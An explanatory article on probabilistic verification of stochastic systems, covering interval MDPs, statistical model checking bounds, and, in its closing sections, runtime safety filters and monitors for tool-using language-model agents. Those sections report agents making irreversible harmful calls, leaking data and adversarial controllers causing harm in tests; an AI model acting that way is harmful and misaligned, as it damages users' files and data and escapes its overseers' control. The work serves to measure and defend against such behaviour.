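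A simulation relation proves that a model covers the real system by pairing real states with model states so that the model can match every real step. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves such a relation for its models, so verification results can carry over to the real system. An exact relation keeps runs matched at every step, so the guarantee does not weaken over an infinite horizon.

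*Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) points out that the correctness of many methods for building interval MDPs from continuous systems often depends on a simulation relation that the methods leave unstated. The paper defines a version of this relation for systems in which both the agent and the environment make choices, and covers the infinite-horizon task of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states.

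*Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025) uses an approximate relation, written (ε, δ), in which δ is the share of probability that the model can't match in one step. If the model is a Markov chain with the same states as the real one, the smallest possible δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between their transition probabilities, the same quantity as in the error formula. This offers another explanation of why the formula holds. A real run and a modelled run can end differently only if they separate at some step, and the probability of that is at most δ for each step before the outcome is decided. If δ is 0.0001 and runs last 100 steps on average, the two failure probabilities differ by at most 0.01. Over an infinite horizon with no bound on run length, any δ above zero could eventually leave no guarantee at all.

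### Putting the uncertainty into the model

An engineer can account for model error by using an interval MDP, or more generally a robust MDP, in which each action has a set of possible probability distributions. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) notes that computing a single failure probability and adding an error term separately gives conservative results, while an interval MDP carries the error through the calculation. For the retrying agent, the error formula gave a range of 0 to 0.2, but the true range was 0.05 to 0.15.

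For an upper bound on the failure probability, the environment chooses the worst distribution in the set at every step. Value iteration therefore needs an extra optimisation in each update, which sorting makes cheap:

1. Sort the successors by their current estimates, with the highest first.
2. Give each successor the lowest probability in its range.
3. Distribute the remaining probability in the sorted order, raising each successor to its upper limit before moving to the next, until nothing remains.

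Take the retrying agent with an uncertainty of 0.0005 in each exit, so that the probability of staying lies between 0.989 and 0.991. The lowest probabilities are 0.0005 for failing, 0.989 for staying and 0.0085 for finishing, which leaves 0.002 to distribute. "Failed" has the highest estimate and takes 0.001, which brings it to its limit of 0.0015. The working state takes the other 0.001, and "finished" gets nothing more. The update is therefore

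xₖ₊₁ = 0.0015 + 0.99xₖ

and its fixed point is 0.15. Sorting in the opposite order gives 0.0005 + 0.99xₖ and the minimum of 0.05.

Sorting also avoids listing all the extreme distributions. In an example from Haddad and Monmege, ranges on three successors give five extreme distributions, and the number can grow exponentially with the number of successors. For n successors, the sorted update takes about n log n operations.

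Meggendorfer and colleagues give similar shortcuts for other kinds of uncertainty. For example, if only the sum of absolute differences is limited, moving probability equal to half that limit from the successors with the lowest estimates to those with the highest gives the worst distribution. They also handle sets with curved boundaries, such as all distributions within a given Euclidean distance of an estimate.

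### Bounding the minimum and the maximum

An interval model has a minimum and a maximum failure probability, and the program has to compute a lower and an upper bound on each. The table shows these four bounds for the retrying agent after 271 updates, again with an uncertainty of 0.0005 in each exit.

| Quantity | Estimate from below | True value | Estimate from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum failure probability | 0.047 | 0.05 | 0.112 |
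| Maximum failure probability | 0.140 | 0.15 | 0.206 |

Only the estimate of the maximum from above, 0.206, supports a claim of safety. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, proved that "interval value iteration" converges without discounting. The method starts both ends of the interval at zero, so the maximum it reports approaches the true one from below, although its name may suggest that it bounds the maximum from both sides.

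Current tools have the same weakness. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) presents a package that runs the sorted update on graphics processors. On the largest of 35 models, with a horizon of 200 steps, the package took 30 seconds and PRISM took 1,235. But for an infinite horizon, it stops when the last change is below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, this rule stops the example at update 271 and returns 0.140 as the worst case. This upper end is too low, even though the range looks like a cautious allowance for uncertainty. According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, PRISM's method for interval models also stops this way.

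Haddad and Monmege extended interval iteration to interval MDPs, giving lower and upper bounds on both the minimum and maximum probabilities. Meggendorfer and colleagues extended the approach to general uncertainty sets. Their algorithm has the same steps as for an ordinary MDP but uses the worst-case update. Their program uses optimistic value iteration instead because it is faster.

They compared the program with PRISM on four interval models with about 21,000 to 217,000 states. The program took 52 to 88 seconds to reach a precision of one millionth, while PRISM took 25 to 111 seconds and gave no guarantee. The program was much faster than earlier methods for long-run averages, which explicitly build the game between agent and environment. On a 100 by 100 grid, it took 6 or 12 seconds depending on the variant, while the explicit method did not finish within its 15-minute limit. Some models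 with over a million states took less than a minute. The guarantee therefore adds little running time, at least when the support is known.

### Ranges that include zero

Meggendorfer and colleagues call this condition the constant-support assumption. It requires all distributions in an action's uncertainty set to have the same possible successors. The environment can then change how long a loop lasts, but not whether it has an exit. End components depend only on the agent's actions and can be collapsed as in an ordinary MDP.

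Allowing a transition probability to be zero can abruptly change the range of possible failure probabilities. Suppose an agent waits for a door to open and then makes one attempt, which fails with probability 0.5. If the door opens with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01 per step, the failure probability is exactly 0.5. If the range is 0 to 0.01, the door may never open, so the minimum failure probability drops to 0. The maximum is still 0.5, but waiting now forms an end component, and the upper estimate stays at 1 unless the algorithm corrects for it.

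Haddad and Monmege's search for end components therefore depends on what the ranges permit. If an action must leave a set with some probability, the algorithm deletes the action. If the action could stay inside, the algorithm keeps it and sets the upper limits for leaving to zero. For the minimum, it can merge the resulting components into the safe state as before. For the maximum, it must exclude only the distributions that never leave, which may require splitting one action into several.

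Sometimes there is no worst case. In an example from Meggendorfer and colleagues, adapted here to failures, an agent in a loop fails with probability p per step and finishes with probability p². Its overall failure probability is 1/(1 + p), which approaches 1 as p approaches 0. At p = 0, it drops to 0 because the agent never leaves the loop.

If the agent also has choices, the environment may be able to trap it in one part of an end component, so collapsing the component is no longer correct. Meggendorfer and colleagues have an efficient two-sided algorithm for some objectives in this case. For others, the program may have to try every possible support, and the number of supports grows exponentially. It may help to know a minimum probability for the transitions that exist. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) describes this as a relatively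 light assumption for many realistic systems.

### Errors that share a cause

The methods above let the transition probabilities vary independently for each state and action. This property is called rectangularity, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that it makes efficient computation possible. It can also make the bounds wider than necessary.

Suppose a drone flies out and back in a wind of unknown strength. It fails on the way out with probability w and on the way back with probability 0.2 − w, where w lies between 0 and 0.2. Since the same wind affects both legs, the overall failure probability is between 0.19 and 0.2. A rectangular model lets the two probabilities vary independently, so it allows the wind to be favourable both ways or unfavourable both ways, and gives bounds of 0 and 0.36. These bounds are valid, but most of the width between them comes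 from winds that can't occur. Splitting the range of w into small pieces and solving the model for each would tighten the bounds, but would require many more runs.

### Loops with memory

In a Markov chain, the hundredth retry is exactly as risky as the first. Real retries may become riskier as a gripper wears down, a battery drains, or a failed attempt leaves things in a worse condition for the next one.

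Suppose the retrying agent's risk of failure rises from 0.001 to 0.01 per step after 50 retries, while its probability of finishing stays at 0.009. It fails within the first 50 steps with probability 0.1 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) = 0.040. With probability 0.605, it has neither failed nor finished by then, in which case it eventually fails with probability 0.01/0.019 = 0.526. The total probability of failure is 0.040 + 0.605 × 0.526, or about 0.36.

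If the developers stop every test after 50 steps, they could easily fit the model only to early retries. That model has one working state and the original probabilities, and interval iteration certifies its failure probability as 0.1, to within one millionth. The mistake doesn't show up in the computation, because the chain is consistent. To find it, the engineer has to compare the failure rates of early and late retries.

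A chain fitted to complete runs gives the correct overall failure probability. Averaged over all its steps, the agent fails with probability 0.0050 per step and finishes with probability 0.0090, so the chain's overall failure probability is 0.36, which matches the real figure. They match because a chain with the right average flows between its states also has the right proportion of runs ending in each absorbing state. But the chain is wrong about how the risk of failure changes during a run, which would mislead an engineer choosing a step limit. It gives a probability of 0.18 for failing within 50 steps, when the real figure is 0.04. For an agent that has already made 50 retries, it still gives a failure probability of 0.36, when the real figure is 0.53.

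Ranges can cover this kind of memory without recording it. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove, for interval models and for closed uncertainty sets with constant support, that the worst case is no worse when the transition distributions depend on the whole history than when they are chosen once and stay fixed. If the risk per step always lies between 0.001 and 0.01, the failure probability therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.526, whatever makes the risk change. The ranges have to include the risk on late retries, and ranges estimated from data hold only with some confidence level.

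### Adding a counter

The modeller can get the correct value of 0.36, rather than a range, by including the number of retries in the state. The retrying agent then needs 51 working states, one for each count from 0 to 49 and one for "50 or more", where the risk no longer changes. That last state keeps its loop, so the model still covers an infinite horizon.

Adding such a counter to every state of the bridge maintenance chain would give up to 1.4 million states, which current tools can handle. Grand-Clément describes a more general method, which uses a separate copy of every state for each time period so that the probabilities can depend on time. Recording which states came before enlarges the model far more. With 100 states, recording the last three gives up to a million combinations, each of which needs its own transition probabilities and has less data to estimate them from.

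A modeller can combine a counter with a range when nobody knows how the risk develops later. Suppose the modeller trusts the figures for the first 50 retries and assumes only that the risk per step lies between 0.01 and 0.02 after that. The failure probability from the 50th retry onwards is then between 0.526 and 0.690, and the overall failure probability is between 0.36 and 0.46. The model still needs only 51 working states.

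## What can be guaranteed when the probabilities are estimated from data?

The ranges in an interval MDP usually come from data. Suppose an engineer has logged 240 runs of the retrying agent, totalling 24,000 steps, and 24 runs failed. The observed risk per step is 0.001, but the true risk may be higher. Any bound computed from this sample therefore holds only at a certain confidence level.

A confidence level of 95 per cent describes the method, not any particular interval. If many engineers each collected fresh data and applied the same method, about 95 per cent or more would get an interval containing the true failure probability. The rest would get a wrong interval and have no way of knowing. The statement "at most 0.15, with confidence 95 per cent" therefore contains two probabilities, 0.15 for the agent failing in a run and 95 per cent for the data producing a correct bound.

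More data narrow such an interval, but slowly, because halving the width takes about four times as many samples.

### From counts to bounds

Statistical model checking estimates a system's probabilities by sampling its behaviour. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the usual procedure for an MDP with unknown probabilities:

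1. Run the system and count how often each successor follows each state and action.
2. Choose the total allowed error δ, which is 0.05 for a confidence level of 95 per cent, and divide it among all the ranges.
3. Put a range around each observed frequency, wide enough to miss the true probability with at most that range's share of δ.
4. Solve the resulting interval MDP for a lower and an upper bound.

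If every range contains its true probability, the real system is one that the interval MDP allows, so the bounds hold. The probability that at least one range misses its true probability is at most the sum of the shares, which is δ.

Dividing the error among many ranges increases the required number of samples only slowly, because that number depends on the logarithm of each share. The bridge maintenance chain has 227,468 transitions. With Hoeffding's inequality, explained below, giving each transition an equal share of δ requires about 4.3 times as many visits per state as a single range would. Getting those visits is harder, because some states come up in very few runs.

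Many transitions need no range. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, point out that an action with a single successor needs none and an action with two needs only one. For the maximum probability, transitions inside an end component need no range either, because collapsing the component removes them. On one benchmark, a protocol for assigning network addresses, these savings and better ranges cut the number of samples from 8,880 to 112, and the bounds were 0.066 apart. On a model of a wireless network, they cut the number of samples from 2.5 million to 179,000, but the bounds were still 0.91 apart.

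### Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson ranges

The simplest range comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities. After n visits, the range extends

c = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

on either side of the observed frequency, where δ is now the error allowed for this one range. To estimate the retrying agent's risk of 0.001 per step to within 0.0005 at 95 per cent confidence, an engineer needs n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.0005²), or about 7.4 million visits.

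Hoeffding's inequality ignores the observed frequency, although the frequencies of rare events vary much less in absolute terms than those of common ones. The Clopper–Pearson range takes this into account. Its upper end is the largest failure probability at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, has probability at least δ/2. Its lower end is the smallest failure probability at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, has probability at least δ/2. For 24 failures in 24,000 visits, the range runs from 0.00064 to 0.00149. Hoeffding's inequality needs 7.4 million visits, about 300 times as many, for the same accuracy.

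The difference is much smaller for frequencies near one half, where both methods need the most samples. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that an accuracy of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence takes 18,445 samples with Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson. When Meggendorfer and colleagues compared worst cases over whole models, Clopper–Pearson needed only about 1.28 times fewer samples on average. But failures are usually rare, so the worst case is rather misleading here.

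If there were no failures in N visits, a one-sided version of the same reasoning gives an upper bound on the risk per visit. A risk of p per visit produces no failures in N visits with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which equals 0.05 when p is about 3/N. The risk per visit is therefore at most about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence. For 3,000 visits without a failure, the bound is about 0.001.

The textbook confidence interval based on the normal distribution is a bad choice here, because it shrinks to the single value 0 when no run fails, however few runs there were. Budde and colleagues call a method sound only if it reaches the stated confidence whatever the true probability is. They surveyed the default methods of statistical model checkers. Ten of the tools let users request a given accuracy for a probability, and only two of those used a sound method by default.

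### Simulating whole runs instead

For a fixed policy, the engineer can estimate the overall failure probability without the model by counting how many runs fail. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 runs are enough to estimate the retrying agent's failure probability of 0.1 to within 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence. These runs contain about 74,000 steps, a hundredth of the 7.4 million needed to estimate the probability of the single exit.

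The loop magnifies an error in the exit probability about a hundredfold, so the estimate of that probability has to be a hundred times more accurate, which takes ten thousand times as many samples. Each run supplies a hundred samples, so a hundred times as many runs are needed.

The model does much better with Clopper–Pearson ranges, but it still doesn't give the best result. The table shows each method's result for the engineer's 240 runs, of which 24 failed and 216 finished. The model needs a range for each of the two exits, so each range gets half of the allowed error.

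| Method | Range | Bounds on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hoeffding | 0 to 1 |
| Model | Clopper–Pearson | 0.054 to 0.169 |
| Whole runs | Hoeffding | 0.012 to 0.188 |
| Whole runs | Clopper–Pearson | 0.065 to 0.145 |

The first row is useless because Hoeffding's inequality does not rule out, from the data, an agent that can never finish and so keeps going until it fails. Only the last row proves that the agent meets a limit of 0.15.

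Counting whole runs also needs no Markov assumption. The runs have to be independent and start under the same conditions, but within a run the risk may depend on anything that has happened so far. For the agent whose risk rises after 50 retries, complete runs give the correct 0.36 even if nobody notices the rise. Direct simulation is the better method for estimating how often one fixed policy fails, provided that failures aren't too rare and every run ends reasonably soon.

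Meggendorfer and colleagues suggest a middle way, which is to treat part of a model as one big step and estimate only the probability of each exit. For the retrying agent's loop, this is the same as counting whole runs. On their benchmarks, merging simple chains of states reduced the number of samples by a modest factor of 1.23 on average, and they found no larger group of mutually reachable states for which merging helped. If the choice of actions inside such a group is left open, each combination of actions needs its own estimate.

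### When a model is needed

Direct simulation can be impractical when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails only if three faults occur in a row, each with probability 0.01, so that one run in a million fails. An engineer would need about three million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. An engineer who can start the simulator in any state can instead test each fault separately. If each fault occurs in 1 per cent of its 10,000 trials, the results bound the failure probability between about 0.5 and 2 in a million.

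This advantage depends on being able to start runs in any state. If every run has to start in the initial state, only one in 10,000 gets as far as the third fault, so 10,000 trials of that fault take 100 million runs. The calculation also relies on the Markov assumption. If one fault makes the next more likely and the states don't record this, the product of the three probabilities is too low.

Open choices are another reason to build a model. A simulator has to settle each choice, often by tossing a coin. If it does this at every step for the quiet-and-busy agent, the estimate approaches 0.2, while the true maximum is 0.3. Trying many rules for making the choices helps, but Brázdil and colleagues note that this gives only a statistical lower bound on the maximum.

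Counts also remain useful after the policy changes, because they describe what the environment does after each state and action. An engineer who retrains the network can put the new policy into the old interval model and solve it again, whereas direct simulation needs new runs. The new bounds are valid even if the engineer chose the policy using the same data, because all the ranges hold simultaneously with probability 95 per cent. The new policy must keep to actions that the old data cover, since the range for an untried action is 0 to 1.

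Finally, some runs may never end, so a simulator has to stop them at some point. Counting every interrupted run as a failure gives a valid upper bound, and for the retrying agent a cut-off at 500 steps adds less than 0.007 to the bound. For the agent that leaves its loop once in a million steps, the same cut-off would interrupt nearly every run, and the upper bound would be close to 1. The simulator could also stop a run once it enters a set of states it can't leave, but Budde and colleagues explain that recognising such a set requires some knowledge of the system's structure and a record of the states visited.

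### What no finite sample can exclude

Suppose a robot stands still for a million seconds and nothing hits it. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/N on the risk per second after N seconds without a collision, so here the risk is at most three in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. The probability of failure over the next hour is then at most about 0.011. Over an infinite horizon, the upper bound is 1 however long the test was, because 3/N is always positive and any constant positive risk eventually leads to a collision.

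Guarantees for an infinite horizon therefore need some knowledge that doesn't come from the samples, and the literature mostly uses one of two kinds.

The first is the support, which lets a graph search find the states that can't lead to failure. Kueffner and colleagues call this the "grey box" setting.

The second is a lower limit p_min on every transition probability that isn't zero, which gives a "black box" setting. A transition that exists then stays unseen in n visits with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* uses this to calculate how many visits are enough:

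n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

For a p_min of 0.001 and an error of 0.05, this gives 2,995 visits, which is approximately the 3/N bound solved for N. For a p_min of one in a million, it gives about three million visits. A program can use part of the allowed error to learn the support this way and the rest to estimate the probabilities.

When the unknown system is a computer model, p_min can often be read directly from it. For a real environment, choosing a value of p_min is a strong assumption, because it rules out every failure rarer than that value.

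Knowing the support can be enough even with infinitely many states. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, consider systems with known equations of motion and random disturbances whose probabilities are unknown. They assume that the disturbances lie in a known bounded set and can occur anywhere in it. They first look, without using data, for a region inside the safe set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. They then use samples to bound the probability of reaching that region safely within a fixed number of steps.

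The samples thus cover only a finite stretch of time, and the region covers all the time after it. Wu and colleagues also prove that if no such region exists, the system eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1 from every starting state. The retrying agent's "finished" state is such a region. If the engineer weren't certain that the agent stays there, neither 240 runs nor 240 million would give an upper bound below 1.

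### Algorithms for MDPs with loops

Brázdil and colleagues gave the first algorithm that provides statistical upper and lower bounds for general MDPs with an infinite horizon without needing to know how quickly the process settles down. It stores only a few numbers for each state and action, and no transition counts. It averages many samples before each time it updates a bound, and treats a region as an end component once the process has stayed there long enough. The algorithm was meant to prove that such bounds are possible. For one benchmark with 272 states, it would need about 10³³⁸ steps before its first update.

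*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* made the approach practical by keeping the counts. It assigns each successor the lowest probability in its range, then treats the leftover probability as safe when computing the lower bound on failure and as failed when computing the upper bound. For example, if an action is tried five times and leads to failure once and a safe end four times, an allowed error of 0.1 per range gives c = 0.48. The probability of a safe end is then at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, so the failure probability is at most 0.68. After 500 tries, the bounds are about 0.1 apart.

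The program alternates between running simulations and recomputing the bounds, and it uses the current bounds to choose actions in the simulations. It lowers the upper bounds in an end component only after enough visits to make it unlikely that it has missed an exit. These are some of the widths between the bounds after 30 minutes.

| Model | States | Number of successors known | Only p_min known |
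|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| csma | 1,038 | 0.001 | 0.29 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |

Knowing how many successors each action has helps a great deal. On the largest model, the program learned nothing without this information. Kueffner and colleagues later found that the original code divided the allowed error incorrectly, so the published bounds may be somewhat too narrow.

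Kueffner and colleagues also found a more general mistake. Most of these programs compute bounds, collect more data if the bounds are too wide, and try again, each time using the full allowed error probability. A 95 per cent range is valid for a number of samples fixed in advance, but checking repeatedly until the result seems good enough raises the probability of getting a wrong range. Someone who computed Hoeffding's range after every sample, forever, would with probability 1 eventually get one that excludes the true value. This mistake invalidates the correctness proofs of most earlier work, although they could not find a case in which the programs using Hoeffding's inequality reliably fail, because those ranges are so wide.

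The 2019 algorithm was meant to avoid the mistake by allowing an error probability of δ/2 at the first check, δ/4 at the second, and so on. A better remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of ranges that are all valid at once with the stated probability, however long sampling continues.

One way to build such a sequence is to test every candidate value separately. The program keeps a ratio for each candidate, starting at 1. After each sample, it multiplies the ratio by the probability of the observed outcome estimated from the earlier data, divided by the outcome's probability under the candidate. For the true value, the ratio stays at 1 on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 0.05. The program can therefore discard any candidate whose ratio reaches 20. If the risk estimated from earlier data is 0.001 and the candidate is 0.5, each safe step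 roughly doubles the ratio, so a candidate whose ratio is 1 is discarded after five safe steps in a row.

The best version tests whole distributions over the successors and directly bounds the weighted average that value iteration needs, instead of estimating the individual probabilities. Kueffner and colleagues report that it reduced the number of samples by an overall factor of about 50 compared with a corrected version of the 2019 algorithm. These are approximate sample counts for four of their benchmarks, all with known support and a confidence level of 90 per cent.

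| Model | States | Target precision | Corrected 2019 method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| manymecs | 62 | 0.05 | 1,940,000 | 400,000 |
| evade | 613 | 0.2 | 10,000,000 | 317,000 |
| csma | 1,038 | 0.1 | 390,000 | 21,000 |
| firewire | 14,824 | 0.05 | Over the time limit | 139,000 |

The number of states is a poor guide to the number of samples needed. For the same precision, the model with 62 states needed almost three times as many samples as the one with 14,824. These precision targets are also far coarser than the one millionth that is usual when the probabilities are known. The number of samples grows roughly with the inverse square of the target, so going from 0.05 to 0.005 would take about a hundred times as many, or about 14 million for the firewire model.

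## What has been done for agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model reads a goal in plain language, calls a tool such as a file editor or an email program, reads the result and then chooses its next call. Few researchers have tried to compute how likely such an agent is to do harm. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of these agents. Only one used a probabilistic model, while 13 used temporal logic, a language for rules such as "log in before reading data". The true number of probabilistic studies is somewhat higher, since a repeated search found ten more studies that seemed eligible, including one that learns an MDP.

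### Turning a transcript into states

The full state of such an agent is its transcript, meaning every prompt, tool call and reply so far. Long transcripts rarely repeat, so nobody can count how often each one leads to harm. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, replace the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has permission to write. Five facts give at most 32 states. Each type of tool call becomes an action. One of the facts records whether the agent has made an irreversible harmful call, and it stays true once it becomes true, so the unsafe states are absorbing.

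This leaves out most of what the agent reads and writes. If the action is "send email", sending a harmless message and leaking a customer list are the same action in the model, unless the engineer adds a fact or splits the action in two. The facts also omit how often the agent has already tried something. Harm that the engineer didn't think of doesn't count as failure.

Engineers usually choose the facts by hand. Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, propose to build the states from recorded runs instead.

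### An upper bound from ordinary logs

Baheri and Wei put a filter between the language model and its tools. For each state, the filter lists the permitted calls, which always include HALT, a call that hands control to a human and ends the run safely. They aim to bound the probability of irreversible harm within T executed calls for every controller that makes only permitted calls. A controller is anything that picks the calls, and it may use the whole transcript, choose at random, or try to cause harm.

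The bound relies on five assumptions:

- The next state depends only on the current state and the call, whatever else is in the transcript.
- Unsafe states are absorbing.
- HALT leads from any other state to a safe absorbing state.
- The tools respond in the same way whichever controller makes the call.
- For each state and call, the engineer can list every possible next state, though not the probabilities.

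A list with too many next states only loosens the bound, but a list with one missing can invalidate it.

The probabilities come from logs of earlier runs. In those runs, the agent chose its calls in response to earlier results, so the number of times a call appears can depend on the outcomes the engineer wants to count. Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by fixing a number of samples n for each state and call before looking at the data, then using only the first n results. If the logs contain fewer than n, they allow every distribution over the listed next states.

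Otherwise, they allow every distribution whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

β = √(2 · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ) / n)

Here k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of state-and-call pairs with more than one possible next state, and δ is the total allowed error. With k = 2, R = 20, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.116. In the worst allowed distribution, up to 0.058 of probability moves from the safest next states to the riskiest.

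The program runs T updates of value iteration, using the worst distribution for each call and the riskiest permitted call in each state. Because the horizon is finite, the computation leaves no numerical gap. The result is an upper bound on the real risk, with confidence 1 − δ. An operator can replace the language model without computing a new bound, as long as the tools, permissions and definition of harm stay the same.

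As with interval models, the engineer may also use the same logs to choose the filter. The program starts by permitting every call, then forbids one call in one state at a time until the bound is within a chosen risk budget. It always finds a filter, because one that permits only HALT has a risk of 0, though such a filter is useless.

### How close the certificates are to the true risk

Baheri and Wei checked the bound on a grid of 49 cells with known probabilities. The agent must travel from one corner to the opposite one without entering a block of nine unsafe cells in the middle. Each move slips with probability 0.16, and the horizon is 16 moves. Without a filter, the worst controller enters the block with probability close to 1.

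They drew 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes and built a new filter from each dataset, with a risk budget of 0.10 and a confidence level of 95 per cent.

| Logged runs | Average certificate | Average true worst-case risk | Valid certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.076 | 0.002 | 100 of 100 |
| 12,000 | 0.074 | 0.008 | 100 of 100 |

The certificates are valid but loose, at about 38 and 9 times the true risk. They hardly change with more data because the program stops forbidding moves once the bound is within the budget. More data lets it permit more moves, which raises the true risk. When one filter with a true worst-case risk of 0.009 was held fixed, the certificate fell from 0.189 with 3,000 runs to 0.023 with 120,000.

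Outside a test like this, nobody knows the true risk, and an upper bound alone doesn't show how far above that risk it is. A lower bound that holds for every controller wouldn't help, because every filter permits HALT and the lowest risk over all controllers is therefore always 0. A useful lower bound for a particular language model would have to come from runs of that model.

### Language models behind the filter

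The other test environment is a simulated file system in which the agent should change a production file, but only after getting confirmation. Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A filter built on the observed frequencies gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it forbade nothing and certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial controller caused harm in every trial. The robust filter treated unseen calls as completely uncertain and forbade 4.2 per cent of the state-and-call pairs, and the adversarial controller never caused harm.

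The robust filter's certificate was 0.00. If any permitted call could lead directly to harm, the bound would probably have been at least a few per cent with this amount of data. The guarantee therefore seems to depend mainly on the engineer's lists of possible next states and much less on the estimated probabilities.

Baheri and Wei then tested the same filter with seven controllers, which were the scripted agent and three small open-weight models, each model at two levels of output randomness. Each controller ran 150 episodes of at most ten executed calls. Without the filter, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0 to 84.7 per cent. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe, so the average unsafe rate is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For the largest model at its least random setting, the filter reduced the unsafe rate in attacked episodes from 79.5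 per cent to 0.

The filter did not make the agents less successful at their tasks, at least in this small environment. The largest model succeeded in 55.3 per cent of episodes with or without it. The filter raised the middle-sized model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent, because the model went back for the missing confirmation when a call was blocked. The smallest model never succeeded at its least random setting.

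### Testing the Markov assumption

All of this depends on the chosen facts containing the relevant history. Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether the next state still depends on the previous state once the current state and the call are known. The test found no dependence in any of the 160 state-and-call pairs on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test found dependence in 4 of 7 pairs, which shows that it can detect a missing fact.

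But passing the test doesn't confirm that the facts are sufficient, because the test covers only calls that appear in the logs and only one step of history. The retrying agent whose risk rises after 50 attempts would pass, because the previous state is the same working state on early and late retries. Looking further back needs much more data. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, no pair in the grid still had enough data to test.

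They also calculate how much the bound could rise if the Markov assumption is violated. If the history can change the next-state probabilities by at most η, measured as a sum of absolute differences, the bound rises by at most Tη/2 over a horizon of T steps. The same error formula applies to any approximate model with a finite horizon. For T = 10 and η = 0.02, the increase is at most 0.1, twice the risk budget of 0.05 in the file-system tests.

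### ProbGuard: estimating the chance of staying safe

Most other work in this area raises an alarm during a run rather than bounding the risk beforehand. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, again with yes-or-no facts as states. PRISM then computes the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

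Wang and colleagues add one to the count of every transition that makes sense in the domain, so that transitions missing from the data don't get a probability of zero. If a state has ten recorded visits and four possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/14. The result is a single estimate, which may be above or below the true value.

They tested the monitor on household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs per task.

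| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevents most unsafe runs, but also most of the work. A warning seems the better compromise here.

They also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. It raised an alarm before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, there were no false alarms on the safe runs, but the warning time ranged from 15.84 seconds to 0.01 seconds, which is too short to act on. At 0.7, the shortest warning was 0.77 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

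Wang and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing the estimate to within 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household chains. The driving chains stay in the same state with probability above 99.9 per cent, and such loops can magnify an error in one transition by a factor of ten million or more. This makes the same guarantee impractical, so for driving they use plain frequencies and guarantee only the one probability that the monitor checks. This narrower guarantee takes between 185 and 1,016 runs. The lower figure equals the number of whole runs that Hoeffding's inequality requires for the same accuracy. With 30 runs, none of the tested chains has a guarantee.

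### AgentGuard: learning an MDP during the run

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates an MDP from observed frequencies while the agent works, without waiting for a set of recorded runs, and regularly passes it to Storm. In the paper's example, the agent repairs software bugs and can get stuck in loops of searching and patching. Storm computes the maximum probability of a successful repair and the minimum expected number of cycles until completion. If the expected number of cycles is very high, the agent may be stuck in a loop, and the program can stop it.

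These are again single estimates without a time limit. They also assume the best possible choice of tools, because a maximum over an MDP ignores how often the agent picks each tool. An agent that keeps choosing a useless search could still have a high maximum probability of success. The paper presents a proof of concept and reports no results on how well the estimates predict failure.

### SafetyDrift: predicting violations within five steps

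In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) study data leaks that develop over several harmless-looking steps. They sort an agent's situation into five levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated) according to the data it has read, the tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Their Markov chain comes from 285 runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet, and "violated" is its only absorbing state.

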